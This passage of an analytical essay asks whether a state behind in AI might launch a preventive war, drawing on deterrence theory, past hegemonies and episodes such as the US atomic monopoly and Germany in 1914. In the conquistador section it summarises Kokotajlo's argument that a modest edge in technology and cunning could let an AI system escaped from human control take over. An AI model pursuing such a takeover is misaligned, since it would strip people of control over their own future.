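The leader's research might also leak less. Pimpale can imagine labs becoming more secretive once AI secrets are a matter of national security, and AI systems that did the research wouldn't leave to join a competitor. A leader could also keep its best models for its own use so that rivals couldn't distil them. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already hold some models back. But automation would make theft more rewarding, because a thief who stole an AI researcher, rather than just research notes, wouldn't need people who understood the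 research.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a more general reason to doubt that technology will spread to rivals in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article on military technology. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader spent years inventing. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex for this to work well. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite having far better means of spying than Germany had. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another in ways that blueprints don't fully capture, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together exists only in the experience of the organisations that build them.

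Their argument fits some parts of AI better than others. It fits advanced chips very well, and Heffernan reports that China is catching up more slowly in these than in AI models. It hardly applies to a trained model, which works just as well for whoever steals it. It would probably apply to weapons the leader designed with its AI, so a follower could be six months behind in AI but many years behind in those weapons. However, the leader would have to solve the same problems of complexity when it first built them, and a follower with a good enough AI might get much of the experience it lacked from that AI.

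### Nuclear weapons and the disarming strike

A follower with nuclear weapons might be safe even if it fell far behind. In his Perry World House chapter, Fearon considers whether the countermeasures mentioned earlier, such as disconnecting command systems and smuggling bombs past missile defences, would still work as AGI became more capable. If AGI got into a disconnected command system by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run it, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He also doubts that perfect missile defence is physically possible. Governments have never managed to keep out smuggled drugs, and Fearon writes that if AGI could detect all smuggling too, that "would really be something."

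Fearon makes a fair point about the debate, though it is a weak rebuttal. If people may assume that AGI can do anything physics allows, almost no policy makes sense, including racing to get AGI first, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon therefore looks for things AGI couldn't do. It couldn't know where a general would attack if he decided by tossing a coin in private, at least until he gave the order. It also couldn't predict today whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year, because it could never collect enough information.

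Fearon thinks a disarming strike has the same kind of difficulty. On his account, a leader could be confident of success only if all of the following were true:

- It could find almost every weapon at the same time, including submarines at sea, mobile launchers and hidden stocks.
- It could destroy them before the follower launched any.
- It could stop whatever survived, however the follower chose to deliver it.
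- It could trust its own estimate of success without a rehearsal.
- The follower had not already responded by moving, hiding or adding to its weapons.

Fearon expects the effects of hacking to be temporary, so hacking would not avoid the first two conditions. A leader that disabled the follower's communications would still have to destroy the follower's weapons or overthrow its government before the communications were repaired.

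The researcher Edward Geist is even more sceptical. According to Fearon, Geist argues that even the most advanced computer possible may be unable to combine data from enough sensors to find every weapon. AI could also help the follower hide. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes Geist's view that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective and so helps nuclear deterrence survive.

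Pimpale argues the other side, that the technologies for finding weapons, hitting them accurately and shooting down any that survive already exist in some form, but are too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers. AI that did most of the design and production work might make them far cheaper. Pimpale accepts that a follower could respond with countermeasures, and that these tend to be easier than the attack. But a leader with better AI could answer each countermeasure before the follower devised the next.

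Simple arithmetic shows why the two sides can disagree about similar technology. Suppose the follower has 100 hidden weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The leader then has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If it also had a 90% chance of shooting down each surviving weapon, the chance that nothing would get through would rise to about 90%. In this example, an imperfect defence makes an imperfect attack much more likely to succeed, which is why Pimpale thinks missile defence is so important. However, the calculation assumes that the leader knows these percentages and that each weapon's fate is independent of the others. One software fault or clever decoy might save 20 weapons at once. Even if both assumptions held, the leader would have about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

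Building all this would also take time. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years once its AI lead was large enough, and puts the current American lead at about seven months. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have AI as good as the leader had when it started building, long before the leader finished. Pimpale also notes that even extremely capable AI would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. So a disarming strike would require a lead of several years or far faster building than Pimpale estimates. The follower would also have to miss the preparations or be unable to respond to them.

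If the lead stays at a few months, Fearon's case seems much stronger than the opposing one. It is weaker if the leader becomes 100 times as rich and can build faster than the follower can respond, as in the fastest of Sytsma's simulations. Fearon, like Winter-Levy, cites North Korea as evidence that wealth alone makes little difference. But the United States has never been able to find and intercept everything North Korea could launch, and a much richer country with superintelligence might be able to.

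A working deterrent also wouldn't protect everything the follower cares about. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one when its survival is at stake, because it cares more about the outcome than its opponent does. It would find that much harder in a dispute over a distant island or a trade rule. A leader in AI might therefore win a long series of smaller disputes without ever being able to threaten the follower's existence.

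### The limits of a cleverer army

AGI might give a smaller advantage in those lesser conflicts than people expect. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that intelligent opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany conquered France in 1940 with a plan that depended on the French and British not realising in time where the main attack was coming. If they had, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

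Choosing moves at random helps the follower less when the lead is larger. No goalkeeper, however clever, can outguess a footballer who picks a corner at random when taking a penalty, but a goalkeeper as wide as the goal wouldn't need to guess. Similarly, a leader with enough forces to defend and attack everywhere would hardly need to predict the follower's moves.

Weisiger also argues that every successful weapon provokes countermeasures. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and simple nets. But each side can understand the other's technology and respond within months. A follower several technological generations behind might not even work out what was destroying its tanks, so this argument also gets weaker as the lead grows.

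Both sides also have to replace the equipment they lose. Modern firepower destroys it quickly, so an army that used AGI would need a constant supply of new drones and sensors, and its factories would limit what it could do. Fearon adds that even with a brilliant design for a weapon, officials, companies and soldiers still have to make thousands of decisions about how to produce and use it, and they often want different things. These are good reasons to expect a delay between a lead in AI and a lead in military power. They would matter less if robots ran the factories, and a leader that had outgrown the rest of the world could replace greater losses.

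Weisiger's last argument is that military victory may not bring political control. He says the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but couldn't impose the form of government it wanted in either. People in an occupied country might resist even more if they believed every message they saw was AGI propaganda. Nuclear powers have also often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so he doubts even a country with a nuclear monopoly would win everyday disputes.

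Of Weisiger's arguments, this is the one a large lead would weaken least, because a larger economy or cleverer weapons wouldn't remove the obstacle. But the evidence for it comes from occupations by human soldiers, whose deaths voters at home could tire of. If a leader could assign an AI to watch every person in the occupied country, and robots to police them, Afghanistan might be a poor guide. The leader might also not need to occupy the follower at all, if the follower gave in without a fight, as Ben does.

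### Preventing dominance and ending it

Most of these forces work by preventing dominance. If a follower stays close behind or keeps a working deterrent, the leader never becomes dominant, so there is no dominance to reverse. Countermeasures and supply problems delay the leader's military advantage, which may give the follower time to catch up. These forces reduce P, the chance that the threat is real, but do not change the reversal rate.

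Dominance could last longer than a lag of six months suggests, because followers achieved that lag under conditions the leader partly controls. American companies sell access to their models all over the world, and their researchers are free to change jobs and publish papers. A dominant leader could stop much of this. If it also shut down the follower's data centres, even a complete description of the leader's AI would be of little use to the follower.

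Some forces could erode the leader's advantage even after it became dominant. A spy or a disloyal employee might steal its AI. If progress slowed, as Davidson expects it eventually would, a follower that had kept its own laboratories could catch up through independent discovery. A disarmed follower could also rebuild its weapons. Fearon thinks that even a cyberattack that destroyed nuclear forces would probably have only a temporary effect, although rebuilding them could take a long time. The leader would therefore have to inspect or occupy the follower for as long as it wanted to stay dominant. The difficulty of occupation could help end dominance, even though it does little to prevent it.

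The follower has much better evidence about the first group of forces than about the second. It can measure how far behind it is and check whether its submarines are still hard to find, but it can't observe how well theft or resistance would work against a dominant AI power until one exists. Yet even fairly weak forces of the second kind would greatly reduce the expected loss from dominance. With a discount factor of 0.97, a chance of about 3% a year of escaping by any route would halve that loss compared with permanent dominance. Halving the chance that dominance arises at all would reduce it by the same amount.

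## How past dominant powers lost their lead

Nobody has yet seen a dominant AI power lose its position, so a follower has to judge how long dominance lasts from older cases. Habsburg Spain, industrial Britain and the United States after the Cold War each led their rivals for decades and then lost ground. But the Aztec and Inca states, which fell to Spain in the sixteenth century, never recovered, even though Spain later declined.

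### Three leads compared

Spain's lead rested on the Habsburg family's lands across Europe and on wealth from the Americas. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, the historian Paul Kennedy (1989) dates the Habsburg "bid for mastery" to 1519–1659 and says he thinks even this wealth could not pay for 140 years of war on many fronts. Tax records show the strain, with revenue from two Spanish taxes rising more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596 (Carlo Cipolla, quoted in Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics*, 1981). Prices roughly tripled over the same period, so the real increase was perhaps two thirds.

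Britain had lost its industrial lead to the United States by 1900. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, the United Kingdom made 19.9% of the world's manufactured goods in 1860 and 22.9% in 1880. Its share had fallen to 13.6% by 1913, according to Paul Bairoch's estimate, cited in Nicholas Crafts's *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (2020). The United States had 23.6% in 1900, and Germany rose from 8.5% in 1880 to 14.8% in 1913. These numbers are rough. Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* also puts Germany ahead of Britain in 1913, but by 17.7% to 14.0%, a gap of 3.7 percentage points rather than 1.2.

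Britain was still industrialising when the United States overtook it. Macmillan gives figures from Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head (Britain in 1900 = 100). Between 1880 and 1913, Britain rose from 87 to 115 and the United States from 38 to 126.

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer called this "the unipolar moment". Kennedy (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, writes that the moment has gone. He thinks China may already have the larger economy, depending on how currencies are converted. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only about a quarter of the American income per person to have an economy of the same size. Kennedy also says that the United States still has considerable advantages in aircraft carriers, attack submarines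 and overseas bases, so it is too early to conclude that it has lost its lead.

| | Habsburg Spain | Industrial Britain | United States after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the lead consisted of** | Lands in Europe, wealth from the Americas | Manufacturing, trade, finance, the navy | Military reach, technology, a very large economy |
| **A measure of it** | Revenue from two taxes up more than fivefold, 1504–1596 | 22.9% of world manufacturing in 1880 | About 25% of world output today |
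| **How long it lasted** | About 140 years | About a century | About 30 years, if it is over |
| **What eroded it** | Wars it could not afford | Faster growth in America and Germany | Faster growth in China |
| **Attempts to stop the decline** | Higher taxes | A little more public science and technical education | Withdrawal from some commitments, controls on chip exports |

None of these powers dominated its main rivals in the sense the now-or-never argument requires. Imperial Germany, for example, had its own army, universities and tariffs, and its income per person grew by 1.48% a year between 1871 and 1913, compared with 0.81% in Britain. The three cases are therefore more direct evidence about Lead than about Permanence, because they show that countries that stay independent can often catch up.

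### The rising cost of staying ahead

Gilpin argues that a rising state expands until further expansion would cost more than it brings in, and then tries to hold what it has. He attributes its decline to the cost of doing so, which tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it.

He gives several reasons for this. The best weapons become more expensive. Rivals grow stronger and copy the leader's methods, so the same margin of superiority costs more each decade. Allies have little reason to pay their share, because the leader will defend the existing order anyway. A rich society also has to pay people more to become soldiers. Meanwhile, the leader's growth slows as the gains from its earlier innovations run out, and its citizens want to consume more. The leader can't keep up its spending on defence, consumption and investment all at once, and it often cuts investment, which makes the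 next generation poorer than it would have been.

Suppose a leading power's income grows by 2% a year and the cost of keeping its position grows by 4%. If it starts by spending 5% of its income on that position, it will be spending 10% after 36 years and 20% after 71, a rise so gradual that for a long time it would not seem like a crisis.

One of Gilpin's examples is the Dutch Republic, which led Europe in finance and industry in the middle of the seventeenth century. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes raised food prices, so workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive abroad. Britain overtook the Dutch, though they didn't become poor.

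Kennedy's theory overlaps with Gilpin's. He argues that military power depends on economic strength relative to other states, and that no state stays ahead economically forever because growth is always uneven. In *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, he says a leading state must keep its commitments in balance with its means and prevent the technological and economic base of its power from eroding. He calls failing to do the first "imperial overstretch". An overstretched state could in principle give up some commitments, but Kennedy says imperial Spain and Edwardian Britain found it nearly impossible to decide which.

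Overstretch explains Spain's decline well but Britain's rather badly. Gilpin himself quotes an estimate that British governments in the 1860s spent less than £30 million a year on their armed forces. In real terms, that was 1% or 2% of what the United States spent in the 1950s and early 1960s. He also concedes that military costs have tended to take a smaller share of national income in modern times. Britain's lead shrank mainly because other countries industrialised.

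Crafts concludes that British governments could have done little to prevent the country's slower growth. Part of Germany's advantage came from people leaving low-productivity farms for better jobs. This added about 0.36 percentage points a year to German productivity growth but only 0.06 to Britain's, because most people in Britain had already left the land. Tariffs would have hurt Britain more than they helped. He does find one serious weakness, in science. Britain's public spending on science and technology was only 0.06% of GDP in 1914, and its universities had 3,000 science and technology students in 1910, compared with 25,000 at German universities.

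Being overtaken also did Britain surprisingly little economic harm. Crafts cites Deirdre McCloskey's estimate that German industrialisation had reduced British national income by no more than 0.2% in 1913. The estimate doesn't cover the war that began a year later, but it suggests that a declining leader may have weaker grounds for desperate measures than its press coverage implies.

Gilpin argues that dominant states often help their own techniques to spread, which is probably the part of his account that matters most for AI. Empires trained the people they ruled in modern administration and warfare. After 1945, the United States used its trade surplus and gold reserves to rebuild its allies' economies, and Europe and Japan then became its competitors. It had good reasons to do so, since its allies might otherwise have come under Soviet influence. A state that cared only about its lead might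 have acted differently, and American export controls on chips show that governments can change their minds about sharing technology.

Both theories have a poor record on timing. Gilpin wrote in 1981 that American dominance was "under severe strain", partly because of growing Soviet military power. Kennedy's book first came out in January 1988, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. Within four years the Soviet Union was gone and Japan's long expansion was over. Kennedy admits that the book might have come too late had it appeared three years later. He would say, fairly, that he was right about the direction. But a follower deciding whether to go to war needs to know whether the leader will stay on top for 20 years or 200, and neither theory predicts that.

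### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues, against the common view, that a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts *general-purpose technologies* than on being first in the most important new industries. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can improve almost every kind of work. Adopting them widely requires many ordinary engineers who can put them to use, not just a few brilliant inventors.

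Germany's success in new industries before the First World War did not make it richer per person than Britain. Germany led in chemicals, including synthetic dyes, and its share of the patents that foreigners took out in the United States rose from 18.7% in 1883 to 34.0% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 34.6% to 23.3%. Yet in 1913 German income per person was still only 74% of the British level. The United States did overtake Britain on this measure, and cheap electricity there helped to spread electric motors through the factories.

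Crafts explains America's success somewhat differently. The United States had a much bigger home market, cheaper energy and scarcer labour than Britain, so it developed methods that suited those conditions and would often have been a poor choice in Britain. Slow adoption wasn't always a mistake. Most British cotton mills, for example, were right to keep their old spinning machines. Ding and Crafts could both be correct, and we can't judge how much weight each explanation deserves from a single contest between three countries.

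Ding applies his theory to AI and expects the United States to do better than China, because it is better placed to spread computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy. But the theory also implies that a lead of a few months in the best models would matter less than officials in either country tend to assume, and that the real advantage, which comes from using AI throughout the economy, would take a long time to appear. American productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the previous 30 years, and by then the first power stations were nearly half a century old. The country behind would have plenty of time to see such an advantage coming.

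Adoption was slow because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. If AI systems could redesign the factories and operate without workers learning new trades, adoption might take years instead of decades. Ding's history is therefore a good guide if AI is a tool that workers have to learn, but a weaker one if AI replaces them.

### The states that never recovered

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital fell just over two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at their first meeting, and ruled through him and his successors. One successor, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. By 1572 Spain controlled the whole region.

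Daniel Kokotajlo tells these stories in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. He was replying to people who thought that no one could take over the world without first having more power than the rest of it combined. The conquistadors had a minuscule fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought one another. Kokotajlo thinks they won through better technology and greater strategic and diplomatic cunning, and that neither advantage was huge. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. The cases suggest that Lead can turn into Dominance even when the lead looks modest. Kokotajlo drew this lesson for an AI system that escaped human control, but it applies equally to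 a state.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that the Spaniards owed their success mainly to disease. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths started the civil war he found there. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the survivors still vastly outnumbered the invaders, that Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found his most important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Barnett answered that an epidemic destroys a state's ability to organise as well as its population, so a state that loses 90% of its people might lose nearly all its power.

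Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew this concession after reading three history books, and says in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion has not changed. The point about timing is a good one for Mexico, but disease seems much harder to set aside in Peru. Afonso captured ports rather than empires, so his case supports a narrower claim than the other two.

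Cortés also relied heavily on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. Saying that the Aztecs' neighbours overthrew them with Spanish help would be nearly as accurate as saying that the Spanish conquered them. Kokotajlo reasonably counts the alliances as evidence of Spanish cunning, but they also depended on widespread hatred of the Aztecs.

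The Spaniards signed treaties with their allies, but later broke the treaties and took control of everyone. This is a very clear example of the commitment problem. The city of Tlaxcala helped the Spaniards destroy the one local power that might have balanced them, and afterwards could not hold them to their word. A middle-sized country that helped an AI leader subdue its rival could find itself in the same position.

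The size of the Spanish advantage is also open to dispute. Another commenter quoted a military historian who thought that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have been enough alone. If that is right, the conquests are a poor precedent for a state that is seven months ahead, but a better one for a state with superintelligence, whose rivals might understand its weapons no better than the Inca understood cavalry. According to a third commenter, Inca armies learned to fight horsemen and later won more of their open battles against the Spanish, but by then they had already lost most of their empire.

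Copying a conqueror's technology wasn't always enough to end its dominance. Citing Wikipedia, Kokotajlo reports that shipbuilders in the Indian Ocean adopted the Portuguese style of sail within about 20 years. But European warships were still better in other respects, so European powers kept control of the region's sea trade until around 1700, through a system the Portuguese had set up two centuries earlier.

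Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821, 300 years after the Aztec capital fell. Mexico became independent as a new state, since the Aztec state had no government, army or priesthood left to restore. The reversal rate doesn't measure whether a follower will still exist when the leader's dominance ends, which also matters to the follower. By the middle of the sixteenth century, the Aztec state had practically no chance of recovery, even though Spain's dominance was always going to end at some point.

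China's share of world manufacturing fell from 33.3% in 1800 to 6.2% in 1900, according to Macmillan, as the industrial powers overtook it and forced it to accept humiliating terms. But no foreign power ruled the whole country for long enough to replace its institutions, and China is now the main challenger to the United States. Britain did conquer India, which regained its independence after nearly two centuries, but as a new republic rather than as the Mughal empire.

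There are too few cases to support a firm rule, but the fate of a country that fell behind seems to have depended less on how long the leader stayed strong than on whether the country kept its own state. China still had one in 1900 and recovered, though slowly and bitterly, while the Aztecs lost theirs and never recovered. If an AI leader only grew much richer, the Chinese government would have reason to expect another long and bitter recovery, but it would have reason to expect none if the leader disarmed China and dismantled its government.

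### How much the record can show

The reversal rate estimated from past leads depends heavily on which cases are counted. If the three leads in the table lasted 140, 100 and 30 years, there were three endings in 270 years, or about 1.1% a year. With a discount factor of 0.97, that rate makes the expected loss from dominance about three quarters as large as if the dominance were permanent. Gilpin also says that the Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted about a thousand years. Including them lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year and raises the expected loss to more than 90% of the permanent one. A different five cases could give almost any answer between these two, and many outside that range.

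Studying only great powers that lost their lead also biases the evidence towards decline, because it leaves out any that still have theirs. And a century into a power's dominance, observers couldn't tell whether it would last forever or only another century.

These rough figures suggest that a patient follower should take little comfort from the common saying that all empires fall, because most of the loss from subordination comes in the first few decades. An official aged 50 who expects 40 years of foreign domination will probably not live to see it end, and so could favour war without believing in Permanence at all. The follower should take more comfort from how mild some past hegemonies were. Germany grew rich while Britain led the world, so even a very long period in second place would have been a small loss for it.

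Almost every cause of decline in these cases also depended on people. Soldiers wanted higher pay, citizens wanted a better life, rulers died, and skilled workers taught foreigners what they knew. If AGI could remove those weaknesses, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, then we can learn little from the fall of Spain about how long an AI-run regime would last. Even then, poorer countries could still grow faster by copying, provided the leader let them, and allies could leave the leader to pay for their defence.

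The American lead in AI in 2026 still depends on people in nearly all these ways, so history is fairly strong evidence that the lead will eventually erode. That evidence weakens with each dependency the leader removes, and a follower could watch for these changes.

History also suggests that it is hard to predict which power will rise next. Kennedy recalls that as the Soviet Union declined and Japan's economy faltered, few people noticed that China had begun to rise. If the American government had set out in 1988 to stop its most dangerous challenger, it would probably not have chosen China.

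## What happened when leaders thought a window was closing

In 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its government clearly saw the Soviet Union, which was trying to build one, as its most dangerous challenger. Several prominent people wanted to stop the Soviet effort, by force if necessary. But they belonged to the side that was ahead, whereas the now-or-never argument is about what the side that is behind will do.

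### Two deadlines

In the bargaining model, a follower has more reason to take preventive action if it expects the leader's dominance to last, while a leader has more reason if it expects its own lead to fade. If Ben will probably buy his own pump in three years, he can wait, but Ada may consider going after his cart. Convincing both governments that an AI lead would soon erode would therefore give China less reason to attack, but might give the United States more.

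The leader may believe that its lead will fade if it does nothing but become permanent if it acts now, for instance by destroying every rival programme. This belief makes both sides hurry, because the follower then has to worry about being attacked as well as being left behind.

The United States was twice the leader facing a deadline, before the Soviet Union got the bomb in the 1940s and before China did in the 1960s. Japan in 1941 was more like the follower, because it was the weaker state and expected to get weaker still. Germany in 1914 was somewhere in between, because it feared Russia but could probably still beat it.

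### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and Americans disagreed from the start about how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four. In October 1946, American intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

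The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up traces of it on 3 September, and President Harry Truman announced the news on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, the CIA circulated an estimate that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Its analysts had underrated the Soviet supply of uranium and Soviet spying, which had supplied the design of an American bomb. An official who trusted the estimates and planned to decide about war in 1950 would have found that the American monopoly was already over.

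Some people had wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would allow only its firm allies to make atomic weapons and would destroy the plants of any other country that tried. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze its cities if it refused.

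The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, is the most disputed case. Between 1945 and 1948, he argued several times that the West should use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to the Russians. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive war as a communist invention. But when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he said it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it.

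Russell's defenders say that he recommended only a threat, which he expected to work. His critics cite a private letter of May 1948 in which he wrote that a war would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe. The two readings are closer than they seem, because anyone who recommends a threat has to decide what to do if it fails, and Russell was apparently willing to go to war. Still, an ultimatum, unlike a surprise attack, gives the other side a way out. The Soviet Union would have found this one hard to trust. It had already rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, partly because the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working.

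Truman never came close to ordering an attack, partly because he had so few bombs. The United States had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and in the spring of 1947 none was assembled and ready to use. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Most officials also thought that the American public would never accept an unprovoked attack. And as long as they believed the CIA's dates for the first Soviet bomb, they could put off deciding whether to attack. The Soviet Union already had a few bombs by the time the United States had hundreds.

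The idea of preventive war became more popular after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. Truman's administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week if ordered to.

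The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) that American officials saw their nuclear advantage as an asset that was losing its value, and that they took preventive war much more seriously than historians had realised. On his account, they were cautious in 1950 and 1951, while the country was still rearming, and more willing to take risks by 1953, when it had a large lead that they didn't expect to keep. In September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower asked in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

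Trachtenberg's account suggests that a window can reopen. American officials who thought in 1949 that they had missed their chance had a bigger advantage four years later, because the United States had spent those years building bombs. His account also suggests that a temporary lead can tempt a country to act more than a secure lead would, because the country has limited time to use it.

The Soviet Union neither conquered Western Europe nor used the bomb, so the disaster that the advocates of war predicted did not happen. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, though, so Russell and Churchill may have been less wrong about the danger than they now seem. Their proposed remedy was probably the bigger mistake, because the Harmon committee's figures imply that an attack would have killed millions without removing the threat.

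### China's bomb

By the early 1960s, the American government was worried that China would build a nuclear bomb, and President John F. Kennedy was especially alarmed. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options his government discussed included striking Chinese nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

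Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that even with a bomb, China would remain far weaker than the United States and would probably use the bomb cautiously. An attack would only buy time, and the Americans couldn't be sure they had found every plant. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. Seven weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had estimated that the test would probably not come until after the end of the year.

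Kennedy's fear was reasonable given what he knew. China's government had recently presided over a catastrophic famine and spoke casually about nuclear war. But within eight years of the test, President Richard Nixon was in Beijing, looking for help against the Soviet Union. In 1964, Robert Johnson estimated the size of the power shift well, but hardly anyone foresaw what the American and Chinese governments would want from each other by 1972.

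Fuhrmann describes several other governments that seriously considered attacking a nuclear programme and didn't.

| Who considered an attack | Target | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel | Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China, which already had the bomb | China kept and expanded its arsenal |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa | South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them |
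| India, 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 | Pakistan | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | A deal froze part of it for some years; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

When these governments let the window close, the other country usually got the bomb, as they had predicted. None of the target countries has used one in war. That is some evidence against acting early, although a single nuclear war between India and Pakistan would change the conclusion from all these cases.

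### Germany in 1914

In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke said he did not know how he would cope with Germany's enemies after that, so he wanted a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. Jagow wrote this account after the war, when it served his interests to add that he had disagreed. But the account fits what Moltke had told the Kaiser in December 1912, that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better.

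The military part of Moltke's forecast was fairly sound. Russia planned to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border much faster. German strategy depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so a faster Russian mobilisation would have ruined it.

But the forecast left out Germany's industrial strength and Russia's political instability. Germany made about as much steel as Britain, France and Russia combined, and in 1911 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes said that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. The Russian state nearly collapsed in 1905 and did collapse in 1917, largely because of the war. Nobody can say how it would have fared in peacetime.

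Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. The political scientist Dale Copeland puts it at the centre of his explanation of the war. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's rulers wanted to dominate Europe. If so, the closing window may explain the war's timing better than its cause. Christopher Clark spreads responsibility across several governments, including those of Serbia and Russia. I would favour neither extreme, since officials who wanted expansion could also have been sincerely afraid.

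Germany did defeat Russia, the rival it feared. In March 1918, Russia signed a treaty giving up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. But Germany lost the war eight months later, because the fighting had brought in Britain in 1914 and the United States in 1917. About two million German soldiers died. A preventive war can remove the threat that prompted it and still fail, because other countries react to the attack. The bargaining models leave this out because they contain only two states.

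### Japan in 1941

Japan's rulers had more precise figures. In July 1940, the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70% of the American one in late 1941, and expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from America, and its reserves would last two years at most.

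This was a good forecast of relative power, but Japan's rulers had no comparable forecast of how they would win. The American economy was more than five times the size of theirs. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. In August 1941, a government institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. The cabinet hoped that the United States would tire of fighting and negotiate. If a window is the period in which preventive action could still succeed, Japan probably didn't have one. Its leaders were wrong to infer from their worsening position that attacking would help.

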